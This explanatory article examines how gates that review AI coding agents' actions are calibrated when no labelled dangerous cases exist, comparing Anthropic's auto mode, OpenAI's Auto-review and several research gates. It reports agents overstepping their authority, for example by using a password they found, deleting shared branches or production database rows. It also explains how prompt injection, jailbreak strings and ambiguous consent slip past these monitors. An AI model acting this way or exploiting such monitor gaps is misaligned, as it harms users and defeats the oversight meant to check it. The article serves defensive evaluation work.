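# Calibrating oversight of AI agents before any out-of-distribution cases have been recorded

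## Why does a new gate lack the examples it needs?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. It runs commands, changes files, queries databases or sends messages, usually in a series of steps it chooses as it goes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same definition. An episode is one recorded run of an agent on a task, including its actions and their outcomes. Some actions can do irreversible damage, so companies put a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate is a system that checks each proposed action before it runs and either allows it, blocks it or escalates it, which means handing the decision to a person.

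The simplest gate escalates nearly every action to a human. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as deliberately conservative. The default also prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Automatic gates take over most of these decisions, but they need a threshold for how risky an action must look before they stop it. Choosing that threshold well takes examples of both acceptable and dangerous actions. A company that has just deployed an agent soon has thousands of acceptable actions on record, but usually no dangerous ones.

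### From score to decision

Many automatic gates give each proposed action a numerical risk score and compare it with a threshold. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, raise a flag if the score is at least the threshold θ. They score finished sessions, but the rule works the same way for a single action that has not yet run. A gate that can escalate as well as block needs two thresholds, and *STARS* (2026) shows how these sort a continuous score into allow, escalate and block.

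Suppose a company's coding agent proposes a git push, the command that uploads code to a shared repository. The gate intercepts the command and scores it by two rules taken from *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) by Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy. The first rule covers leaks. If an action sends data outside the company, the rule returns the highest sensitivity level the agent has touched during the task, divided by the top of the scale. The agent earlier opened a configuration file of level 3 out of 5, and the repository is hosted outside the company, so the rule returns 0.6. The second rule's score grows with the length of the run and is 0.1 after 20 of 200 permitted steps. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.1) = 0.64. The company has set its gate to allow anything below 0.5, escalate from 0.5 and block from 0.9. The push therefore waits for a developer, who looks at where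 the code is going and decides whether to allow it.

*NEXUS* (2026) scores an agent's plan with a logistic regression on nine features, including the plan's length, its estimated cost and whether it contains irreversible steps. Its data were 428 synthetic cases. On the held-out cases, two very different pairs of thresholds (0.10 and 0.30, or 0.70 and 0.75) produced the same F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, so the data did little to show where the thresholds should be. Other gates have no visible score or threshold. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the gate is a language model whose first stage is instructed to err towards blocking, which has the effect of a low threshold.

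Each of these gates has two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the gate blocks or escalates. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Calibration here means choosing the threshold so that a stated error rate holds.

Suppose the company now has a log of 10,000 of the agent's tool calls, all of which engineers have judged acceptable, but no labelled dangerous calls. The engineers run the log through the gate and find that 40 calls score 0.5 or more, so they estimate a false alarm rate of 0.4%. If the calls were independent, sampling error would put the true rate between roughly 0.3% and 0.55%. Calls from the same session are not quite independent, so the range should be a bit wider. If a 0.4% rate causes too many interruptions, the engineers can raise the threshold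 and estimate the new rate from the same log.

The same calculation for the miss rate gives zero divided by zero. The miss rate would be nil if every dangerous action this agent will ever propose scored above 0.5, and 100% if they all scored 0.2. The log would look identical in both cases, even after another 10,000 acceptable calls. The engineers know that lowering the threshold cannot let more dangerous actions through, and they can count exactly how many extra interruptions a move from 0.5 to 0.3 would cause. But they cannot know whether that move would halve the misses or catch nothing new.

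Even a well-designed gate would have this asymmetry. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) studies monitors that keep adjusting their own thresholds without ever learning which alarms were right, and concludes that the only guarantee they can enforce is one about false alarms. Even the false alarm rate may change when harmless traffic changes and the threshold stays the same, as *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out for detectors of attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules. The company's 0.4% comes from last month's work, so it may not hold if the work changes.

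### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different things

An action is in-distribution if it resembles the data the company used to build or calibrate the gate. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from that data in ways that may make the gate's judgements unreliable. Either kind of action can be harmless or dangerous, though people easily assume that OOD actions are dangerous.

If the company installs a new read-only search tool, the agent's first call to it will resemble nothing in the log, even though it can't damage any file. A git push, by contrast, may use the same command as hundreds of pushes in the log but send private code to a public repository. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes this point, and Anthropic changed its gate to look up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs. Without that information, the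 leak looks like any other push. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector with the same limitation. It registers which operations an agent performs but not the recipient's address, so an agent that recalls a deadline and emails its own team looks the same as one that recalls a secret and emails a thief.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguished unfamiliar inputs from inputs that an image classifier gets wrong. When they moderately brightened test pictures, a network still labelled about 80% of them correctly, so a monitor that rejected everything unfamiliar would have rejected mostly correct answers. The network also made mistakes on ordinary pictures, which a monitor for unfamiliarity is designed to accept. They argue that a safety monitor should aim to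 detect the model's errors directly. Their experiments didn't cover coding agents, but the same logic applies.

Even if the gate only had to detect unfamiliar cases, the company would still need OOD examples, despite having many familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors measure whether an input produces unusual internal features or an uncertain prediction, not whether it is unfamiliar. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard feature-based detector scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is chance, because training had not required the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat. On larger image models, keeping only the most relevant features improved the same detector by more than ten percentage points on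 average. But picking those features required the OOD pictures, and the best choice for one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others.

It matters whether a gate is meant to detect unfamiliarity or danger. *TraceAegis* (2025) sorts an agent's runs into normal and abnormal, so it detects unfamiliarity. Claude Code's auto mode checks an action against rules about harm and against what the user authorised, so it is meant to detect danger. The gate in the running example is also meant to detect danger, and it treats unfamiliarity as a reason to distrust the score. The records it most needs are labelled OOD episodes, both harmful and harmless. The cold start is the period in which it must decide without them.

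### Why nobody has the labels

Dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic had its Claude model rate 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Most of those were presumably fine, since an email to a customer counts as irreversible. If one call in 10,000 is dangerous, an invented but plausible rate, a company must log about 500,000 calls to see 50 dangerous ones. When Anthropic tested auto mode, it had 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees but only 52 real cases of an agent overstepping.

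Finding real cases also takes more work when they are rare. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they calculated that it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were hijacked. An analyst would then have to open about thirteen flagged sessions to find one hijack. The 2% is an assumption, because Abbasi and colleagues treat the real share as unknown.

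A new agent or tool has no history either, and records from another deployment are a poor substitute. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs, and tested them on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack. Only 7 of the 67 AgentDojo tools occur in AgentDrift. No detector trained on AgentDrift ranked the AgentDojo runs better than chance (AUROC 0.47 to 0.52), although one of the same designs reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo. The tools, the style of attack and the meaning of the labels all changed between the two datasets, so the result does not show which change caused the failure. A company that borrows a detector from another deployment also changes all three at once.

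Then someone has to notice the event and record it. Anthropic's 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Much of what goes wrong is never recorded. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, finds that developers deal with the effects of misbehaviour as they occur, before they spread into the project. When a developer corrects the agent and carries on, the transcript becomes a labelled example only if someone goes back to read it. Approvals are also weak labels. Anthropic reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many click without reading, so some of the company's 10,000 "acceptable" calls may have been labelled that way because a user approved them unread.

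People can disagree about whether the gate should block an action. One incident in Anthropic's internal log began with a request to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete a batch of them. Anthropic wants its gate to block this because the user may have meant only the local copies. In a team where everyone means the shared branches, the same record would be labeled as allowed.

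Finally, records become outdated when the agent's model changes. Guérin and colleagues define a monitor's task relative to one particular model, so a new model, which gets different inputs wrong, has a different ideal monitor. The memory-poisoning study found a similar dependence in agents. Across 13 models, its detector's false alarm rate on harmless sessions depended on each model's habits, above all on whether it consulted its memory before sending a message. If the company switches its agent to a new model, its 10,000 calls will only show how the old one behaved. Updating the gate can also require new examples. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which derives a false alarm limit from legitimate examples alone, calls for a fresh set of them after every change to the scorer. A busy agent can supply legitimate examples quickly. The company can rescore any old dangerous cases it has, but they still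 show how the previous agent went wrong.

### What a risk score would need to mean

Kaptein and colleagues encounter the same gap in their theoretical work. They want a score of 0.7 to mean that 70% of the actions with that score are violations, which is a stronger requirement than a threshold with a known error rate. Checking this requires labelled execution traces, which are episodes in which someone has judged whether the agent broke a rule. Reviewers would gather, say, 200 actions that scored about 0.7, check whether roughly 140 were violations, and do the same across the full range of scores. Kaptein and colleagues state that such traces do not yet exist at the scale needed, and they call this the central open problem of their framework.

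The git push's score of 0.64 came from a sensitivity scale that somebody drew up and a step limit that somebody picked, and nobody has counted how often such pushes turn out badly. The formula that combines the two rules gives the probability of at least one violation only if the rules fail independently, but two rules that both react to outside transfers would not. The company's log cannot fix either problem, because all 10,000 calls in it are acceptable. The observed share of violations is therefore zero at every score in the log, and a correction fitted to it would give even the most alarming action a violation probability of zero.

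Kyvvu, the firm where Kaptein and both co-authors work, therefore treats the scores in its product as indicators of severity, not probabilities. In their framework, thresholds should follow from a risk budget, the expected number of rule-breaking tasks that an organisation will tolerate, but nobody can convert that budget into a threshold without knowing how often actions at each score break the rules. People would also have to agree on what counts as a violation, which Kaptein and colleagues regard as a question for regulators and organisations as much as for engineers. Their paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so its claim about missing traces is an informed judgement, not a survey finding. *TrajAD* (2026), which set out to train a detector, reports the same lack of data contrasting normal runs with anomalous ones.

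There are three ways to proceed without the missing labels. A zero-shot bound puts a limit on an error rate, or the rate of some event, using stated assumptions and no labelled OOD examples. Synthetic shift replaces real unfamiliar or dangerous cases with artificial ones, as *TrajAD* does when it corrupts good runs to obtain bad ones. A conservative default is a starting setting that blocks or escalates anything not yet shown to be safe.

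## How have AI developers launched gates with few real cases?

Anthropic and OpenAI launched automatic gates for their coding agents in the spring of 2026, when both companies had few real examples of dangerous actions to test the gates on. In each gate, a language model received a written policy, the user's request and the proposed action, and decided whether the action could run. Both gates were zero-shot, meaning the model had not been trained on labelled examples from the deployment.

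With such a gate, engineers at the company in the running example would write a rule instead of giving the git push a score of 0.64. The rule might forbid any command from sending internal code to an outside destination unless the user named that destination. The model would read the rule, the developer's request ("fix the login bug and push it to my branch") and the exact command, then judge whether the request covers the push. It could do the same for a tool that has never appeared in the company's log, because its general training covered a lot about software. The company could switch the gate on before the agent's first run, but it would still need dangerous actions to measure how often the gate fails.

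### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code first allows any action that uses a tool from a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files, searching text and navigating code. It also applies the user's own permission rules, but suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier.

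Auto mode then allows the agent to write and edit files inside the project folder without further checks. Anthropic reasons that developers can review these edits through version control, and that routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a second model. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to external services and changes to files outside the project.

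At launch, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Anthropic also removes tool outputs, because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). A separate probe scans those outputs and warns the agent if something looks like an attack. Without the removed text, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up.

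Anthropic also tried adding the explanations and tool outputs to the classifier's input, but the classifier then performed worse on the company's real dangerous cases. When Anthropic supplied only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The policy is a fixed template with three parts that a customer can edit. One part lists the places the classifier should trust, by default only the repository the agent is working in. Another has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and skipping review on shared systems. The last part lists exceptions, such as pushing to the session's own working branch. The template has the model check the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose on its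 own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under these defaults, the company's push would normally go through to the working branch, but not if the agent decided on its own to push straight to the main branch.

Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user requests them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. The classifier now also receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

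The classifier runs in two stages. The first stage gives a yes or no in a single token, without reasoning, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage processes the same text and reasons step by step before deciding. Auto mode therefore blocks an action only if both stages flag it, and most actions never need the slower second stage.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode stops the agent and hands over to a person. In sessions without a user interface, it ends the process instead. Anthropic argues that this makes false alarms tolerable, because most lead to only one retry.

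### How Codex's Auto-review decides

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. By default, Codex can read files, edit within a specified folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. It must ask for approval to go beyond these limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains how a second agent can answer these requests in place of the user, while the sandbox's limits stay the same.

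The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It occasionally looks up missing context, with read-only access. Its written policy requires it to block actions such as sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security broadly, and causing damage that is hard to undo. Companies and individual users can replace parts of the policy with their own wording.

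If the reviewer denies a request, it returns its reasons. Codex then has to find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user, and it may not pursue the same result by another route. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last fifty reviews in the same turn. The user can approve the exact action that was denied for one retry. The reviewer receives that approval with the retry, but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

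OpenAI's reviewer reads tool outputs, while Anthropic's classifier doesn't. This lets OpenAI's reviewer see that a job number came from a query, but it also exposes the reviewer to text that an attacker may have planted. Both gates leave many actions unchecked. Anthropic's auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder, and OpenAI's Auto-review doesn't check anything inside the sandbox. An error rate measured only on the reviewing model therefore excludes any harm from those actions.

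### Anthropic's 52 real cases

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary calls, 52 real cases of overstepping, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to an outside party. It calls the 52 cases "overeager actions" because the agent was trying to help but went too far, for example by using a password it happened to find.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
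|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to about 40. It also let through 39 synthetic leaks that the first stage had caught, and misses among real overeager actions more than doubled. Anthropic accepted those misses in exchange for fewer interruptions.

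The 17% would correspond to nine misses among the 52 actions. If the 52 were a random sample of the overeager actions that Claude Code attempts, the 95% interval for the true miss rate would be roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic would need about 220 real cases, four times as many as it had, to narrow that interval to five percentage points either way.

That range is only approximate. Anthropic doesn't state the number of misses, and nine is the whole number closest to 17% of 52. The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The sample also can't include overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read. A gate usually does a little better on cases its developers tuned it on than on new ones, so the true miss rate may be higher than 17%.

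The synthetic set is about twenty times larger, but it covers only data leaks. If the classifier also missed 5.7% of overeager actions, Anthropic should have seen about three misses among the 52, and the chance of nine or more would have been about 1 in 400. The real cases were probably harder. Anthropic found that, in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as consent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

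### OpenAI's synthetic tests and approval rate

OpenAI has published no miss rate on real cases. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's internal traffic undersamples rare, potentially dangerous scenarios, so they measured safety on a mixture of existing and synthetic tests. The reviewer, then GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a collection of agent runs, it would have rejected at least one action in 96.1% of runs.

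The equivalent miss rates are 9.7%, 0.7% and 3.9%, but they aren't directly comparable with each other or with Anthropic's. The 99.3% catch rate covers three kinds of attack, and it falls to 90.2% once destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it, so part of the 9.8% miss rate reflects disagreement about labels. The MonitoringBench figure counts a run as caught if the reviewer rejects any action in it, so it doesn't show whether the rejection came before the harm. Trębacz and colleagues also don't give the sizes of the test sets, so readers can't calculate an interval like the one for Anthropic's 52 cases.

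In a reported sample of real traffic from internal Codex runs in March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the escalated actions that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate, because some users may have approved actions they should have refused.

An approval rate says nothing about misses. Suppose the reviewer handles 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and approves 9,910. All ten dangerous requests could be among the 90 denials, which would make the miss rate zero. They could also all be among the approvals, which would make it 100%. The approval rate is 99.1% either way. More generally, if d is the share of requests that are dangerous, f the false alarm rate and m the miss rate, then

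approval rate = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d × m.

If d is one in a thousand, raising m from zero to 100% adds only 0.1 percentage points to the approval rate. A similarly small rise in false alarms would hide that increase.

Trębacz and colleagues also give an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions, but most of those actions stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside and 720 go to review. The reviewer denies seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three. Asking the user 3 times instead of 720 is good evidence that the gate is convenient, but the evidence that it is safe comes from the synthetic tests and from red-teaming, in which people and AI systems deliberately tried to defeat it. The red-teaming found cases in which the reviewer could be misled.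 Trębacz and colleagues warn users not to treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security, or as protection against a model that hides its intentions.

### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode to Team plan customers as a research preview in March 2026, and planned to extend it to Enterprise and API customers within days. Users had to turn it on, and Anthropic recommended running it in isolated environments. OpenAI released Auto-review in late April. By the end of that month, Auto-review sessions accounted for most of the tokens that OpenAI staff used in the Codex desktop app.

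On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, unless the user had already chosen another default. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. It promised to email the administrators of Enterprise customers before changing their default. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode is the built-in starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

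Auto mode went from preview to default in about five months. The August announcement included no new miss rate for real overeager actions. Anthropic instead argued that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts, citing a controlled study of paid testers, red-teaming by Apollo Research and other companies, and an analysis of real sessions. Such a comparison needs far fewer labels than an absolute miss rate. It can show that one way of supervising an agent leads to less harm than another, even if nobody knows how many dangerous actions either lets through.

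Anthropic had a model rate the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging because it is based on harm that actually occurred. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

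Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both companies' gates against prompt injection, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Without a reviewer, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review prevented around two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is therefore better evidence of how well OpenAI's gate works than of how well Anthropic's does. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

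One of the customer reports in the announcement has the same problem as approval rates. At the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the blocks could all be false alarms, and someone would have to read the blocked actions to find out.

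### Ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode within weeks of its release. They wrote 128 requests for four routine jobs in running software systems: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up stored files. In each request the user's aim is clear, but the exact target, the extent of possible damage or the level of risk is not. Claude Code carried out the requests in auto mode and took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, labelled whether each action went beyond what the user had authorised, and people checked the labels.

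In a test of 253 actions, auto mode missed 115 of the 142 that it should have stopped (81%, with a 95% interval from 73.8% to 87.4%). Its classifier never received 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%), because they were edits inside the project folder. Of the 160 actions it did receive, it missed 70.3% of the risky ones and stopped 31.9% of the acceptable ones. The classifier had reviewed and allowed 64 of the 115 missed actions. The other 51 never reached it, so auto mode would have missed more than a third of the risky actions even with a perfect classifier.

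Ji and colleagues say their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. More than half of the actions in their test were risky, a far higher share than in ordinary work. The labels also depend on how strictly the judge reads an ambiguous request, so a team that reads requests more loosely would count fewer misses. The result applies to the early April version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since changed.

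A gate's miss rate depends on the mix of dangerous actions it faces. If half of a company's dangerous actions were like Anthropic's 52 cases and half were like those of Ji and colleagues, its miss rate would be about 49%. A company with no recorded cases doesn't know its own mix. In both tests, the main difficulty was judging whether the user had consented. Anthropic found that its classifier's errors were mostly about consent, and Ji and colleagues deliberately made consent hard to judge.

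### The same action with and without permission

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested consent separately from the operation itself in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They wrote fifty scenarios, each placing one fixed operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. Two contexts contain valid permission and two do not, for instance because someone has withdrawn it. A gate that blocks or allows every refund gets half of the contexts wrong. Three people with security experience labelled all 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on 186.

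Jing and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and prompt on 160 of these contexts. Two combinations made no mistakes, one using the general model Qwen3.5-27B and the other using gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges text against a supplied policy. So a zero-shot gate can follow permission very well if the policy and the evidence are stated clearly. Qwen3Guard, which uses a fixed list of harmful content instead of the supplied policy, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

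The perfect scores didn't carry over to a second test with 1,215 requests from formal access-control systems, where software can compute the right answer. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them. OpenAI's model wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted requests, or 23%, a problem that the first test hadn't revealed and that would make the model a nuisance in daily use.

The experiments also show that a malfunctioning gate can appear safe. In one setup, the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B had to return its decision, findings and evidence in a structured format. The gate allowed none of the 80 forbidden operations, but the model had correctly denied only 22. The software blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the model's answers. The same failures blocked legitimate work, and only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went through. When Jing and colleagues forced the model's output into a valid format,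 71 permitted operations went through and the gate still allowed no forbidden ones. Blocking an action when the review fails is a sensible precaution, but engineers should count those blocks separately from denials by the model.

Adding a second reviewer can also block legitimate requests. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one of the access-control requests. Jing and colleagues calculated that requiring OpenAI's model to approve them as well would remove that wrong approval, along with 171 correct ones. Auto mode instead lets an action run if either of its two stages approves it, so the second stage reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Which arrangement is better depends on how common dangerous actions are and how much damage they do, which developers don't yet know for a new deployment.

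### A trained classifier in the wrong place

A developer could also train a classifier on labelled examples from somewhere else, though Abbasi and colleagues' results from moving detectors between datasets suggest that this is risky. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) gives an example from a working gate, Parallax, which checks actions with fixed rules, a trained classifier and a language model. Fokou trained the classifier on about 16,000 pieces of text, labelled by whether they contained a prompt injection, and it was 98.8% accurate on held-out text of the same kind.

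In Parallax, the classifier had to judge agents' actions instead. Fokou ran 50 legitimate actions through the strictest setting, and the gate blocked 18. The classifier caused 14 of these false alarms, all on ordinary operations such as writing files and sending emails. It gave each of the 14 a confidence of 1.00, the highest possible value, so raising the threshold would not have separated them from attacks.

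In the default setting, Fokou switched the classifier off for seven types of action and sent those to the language model. The gate then blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions and still stopped 277 of 280 simulated attacks. With only 50 legitimate actions, the actual false alarm rate could still be around 6%. Fokou had also added rules after earlier tests revealed gaps, so the attack figure probably overstates the gate's performance. But the comparison supports Anthropic and OpenAI's choice, because a language model with a written policy did better on these actions than a classifier trained on thousands of labels for a different task.

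The other four false alarms came from the language model. Fokou gives it only the action, without the user's request or any history, so that an attacker has fewer chances to influence it. It therefore blocked some legitimate commands whose purpose wasn't clear from the action alone. The three attacks that got through in the default setting were also ambiguous actions, which the language model had classified as harmless.

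### What a gate can learn from the command alone

A gate that reads only the command and the user's request may fail to predict what the command will do, because the effect can depend on files in the project. The same clean-up command can remove temporary files in one project and delete the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called Caper that first runs each command in a sandbox, gives a language model a short report of the effects, and undoes them all if the model rejects the command. Caper still needs no labelled examples from the deployment.

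Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including auto mode, on 682 tasks in which carrying out the request carelessly causes harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of the tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. They ran auto mode with a different company's agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its result doesn't measure the product that Anthropic's customers use.

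Wu and colleagues also built 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command, but the command is destructive in one and harmless in the other. The existing systems allowed harm in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% for Caper, which blocked only 1.0% of the harmless ones. The gates that judged the text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither. In a separate analysis, Wu and colleagues gave the reviewing model a prediction of the command's effects instead of the observed effects. This reduced harm but not the number of harmless tasks blocked. Observing the effects reduced both, but a sandbox can only be used this way for commands whose effects stay inside it. Caper has to cut off most network access during the trial run because a rollback cannot retrieve data that has already been sent out.

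## What can be guaranteed from ordinary behaviour alone?

The company's log of 10,000 acceptable calls is enough to guarantee a limit on false alarms. It also supports a limit on how often the agent proposes something dangerous, as long as the agent's work stays the same. But no log of acceptable calls, however long, can guarantee a limit on the share of dangerous calls that the gate misses, unless the company adds assumptions that the log can't be used to check.

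### A limit on false alarms

The limit on false alarms comes from conformal calibration, which sets the threshold by ranking the scores of past calls. Suppose the gate has scored nine acceptable calls and a tenth arrives. If the ten calls are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new call is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has a one in ten chance of scoring above all nine old calls. A gate that stops only calls scoring above the highest old score therefore has at most a 10% chance of stopping a new acceptable call. This holds for any scoring method, even a bad one.

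With n acceptable calls and a target false alarm rate α, the engineers sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the score in position k as the threshold:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The gate stops any call that scores above the threshold. A new acceptable call can only do that by taking one of the top n + 1 − k places among all n + 1 calls, and every place is equally likely, so

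chance of a false alarm = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The inequality holds because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Tied scores can only lower the chance, because the gate allows a call whose score equals the threshold.

Suppose the company tolerates false alarms on 0.5% of acceptable calls. Then 10,001 × 0.995 is 9,950.995, and rounding up makes the threshold the 9,951st lowest score. In the log, 49 calls score higher. The chance that the next acceptable call also scores higher is 50 in 10,001, just under 0.5%. With only 100 logged calls, the formula would give position 101, which doesn't exist, so the only way to guarantee a 0.5% false alarm rate is to allow every call.

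The guarantee holds on average over all the logs the company might have collected. A particular log may contain unusually low scores, which would make the threshold too low. If the calls are independent and no scores tie, a log of 10,000 calls gives a true rate of false alarms between about 0.37% and 0.65% in 95% of cases. Engineers who want to be fairly sure that their own gate stays below 0.5% can aim for 0.35%.

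Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, but tool calls in a log may still not be exchangeable, because calls from one session resemble each other. The engineers can avoid this problem by applying the same formula to the highest score in each session instead of the score of every call. If the 10,000 calls came from 500 sessions and the target is 1%, the threshold is the 496th lowest of the 500 session scores, and the gate will interrupt at most 1% of acceptable sessions. The sessions must still be exchangeable, but the calls within a session can depend on each other in any way.

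### When ordinary work changes

If next month's work differs from last month's, the old and new calls are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee lapses. *Beyond AUROC* shows how large the effect can be, using five detectors of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules) on four chat models. The researchers set each threshold for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users.

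One detector, MTK, had false alarm rates between 11.6% and 27.2% on the real prompts, depending on the chat model. On a different collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false alarm rates above 5%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the rate above 5%, but rarely above about 9%. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of real prompts produced fewer false alarms than calibrating it on Dolly prompts, so the kind of prompt mattered, and the small sample doesn't explain the gap.

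The company could make the same mistake by calibrating its gate during a pilot in which engineers gave the agent tidy, well-described tasks. If its false alarm rate then grew by the same factor as MTK's, it would rise from 0.5% to between 1.2% and 2.7%. That would be a nuisance, but the company would notice quickly, because every false alarm interrupts someone, and it could then recalibrate on the new calls.

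Recalibrating the thresholds on real prompts fixed the false alarms in the jailbreak experiments, with MTK's false alarm rate between 3.2% and 5.4%. However, the higher thresholds also let more attacks through. On Llama-3, MTK now caught only 0.2% of SAA attacks, which add a specially chosen string to a harmful request. It still usually ranked these attacks above harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.918, but nearly all of them scored just below the threshold.

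On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of the SAA attacks at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. A company would accept two more false alarms per hundred harmless prompts to catch every attack of this kind. But the researchers could not have found this trade-off from the harmless prompts alone, and found it only because they had 500 SAA attacks to test.

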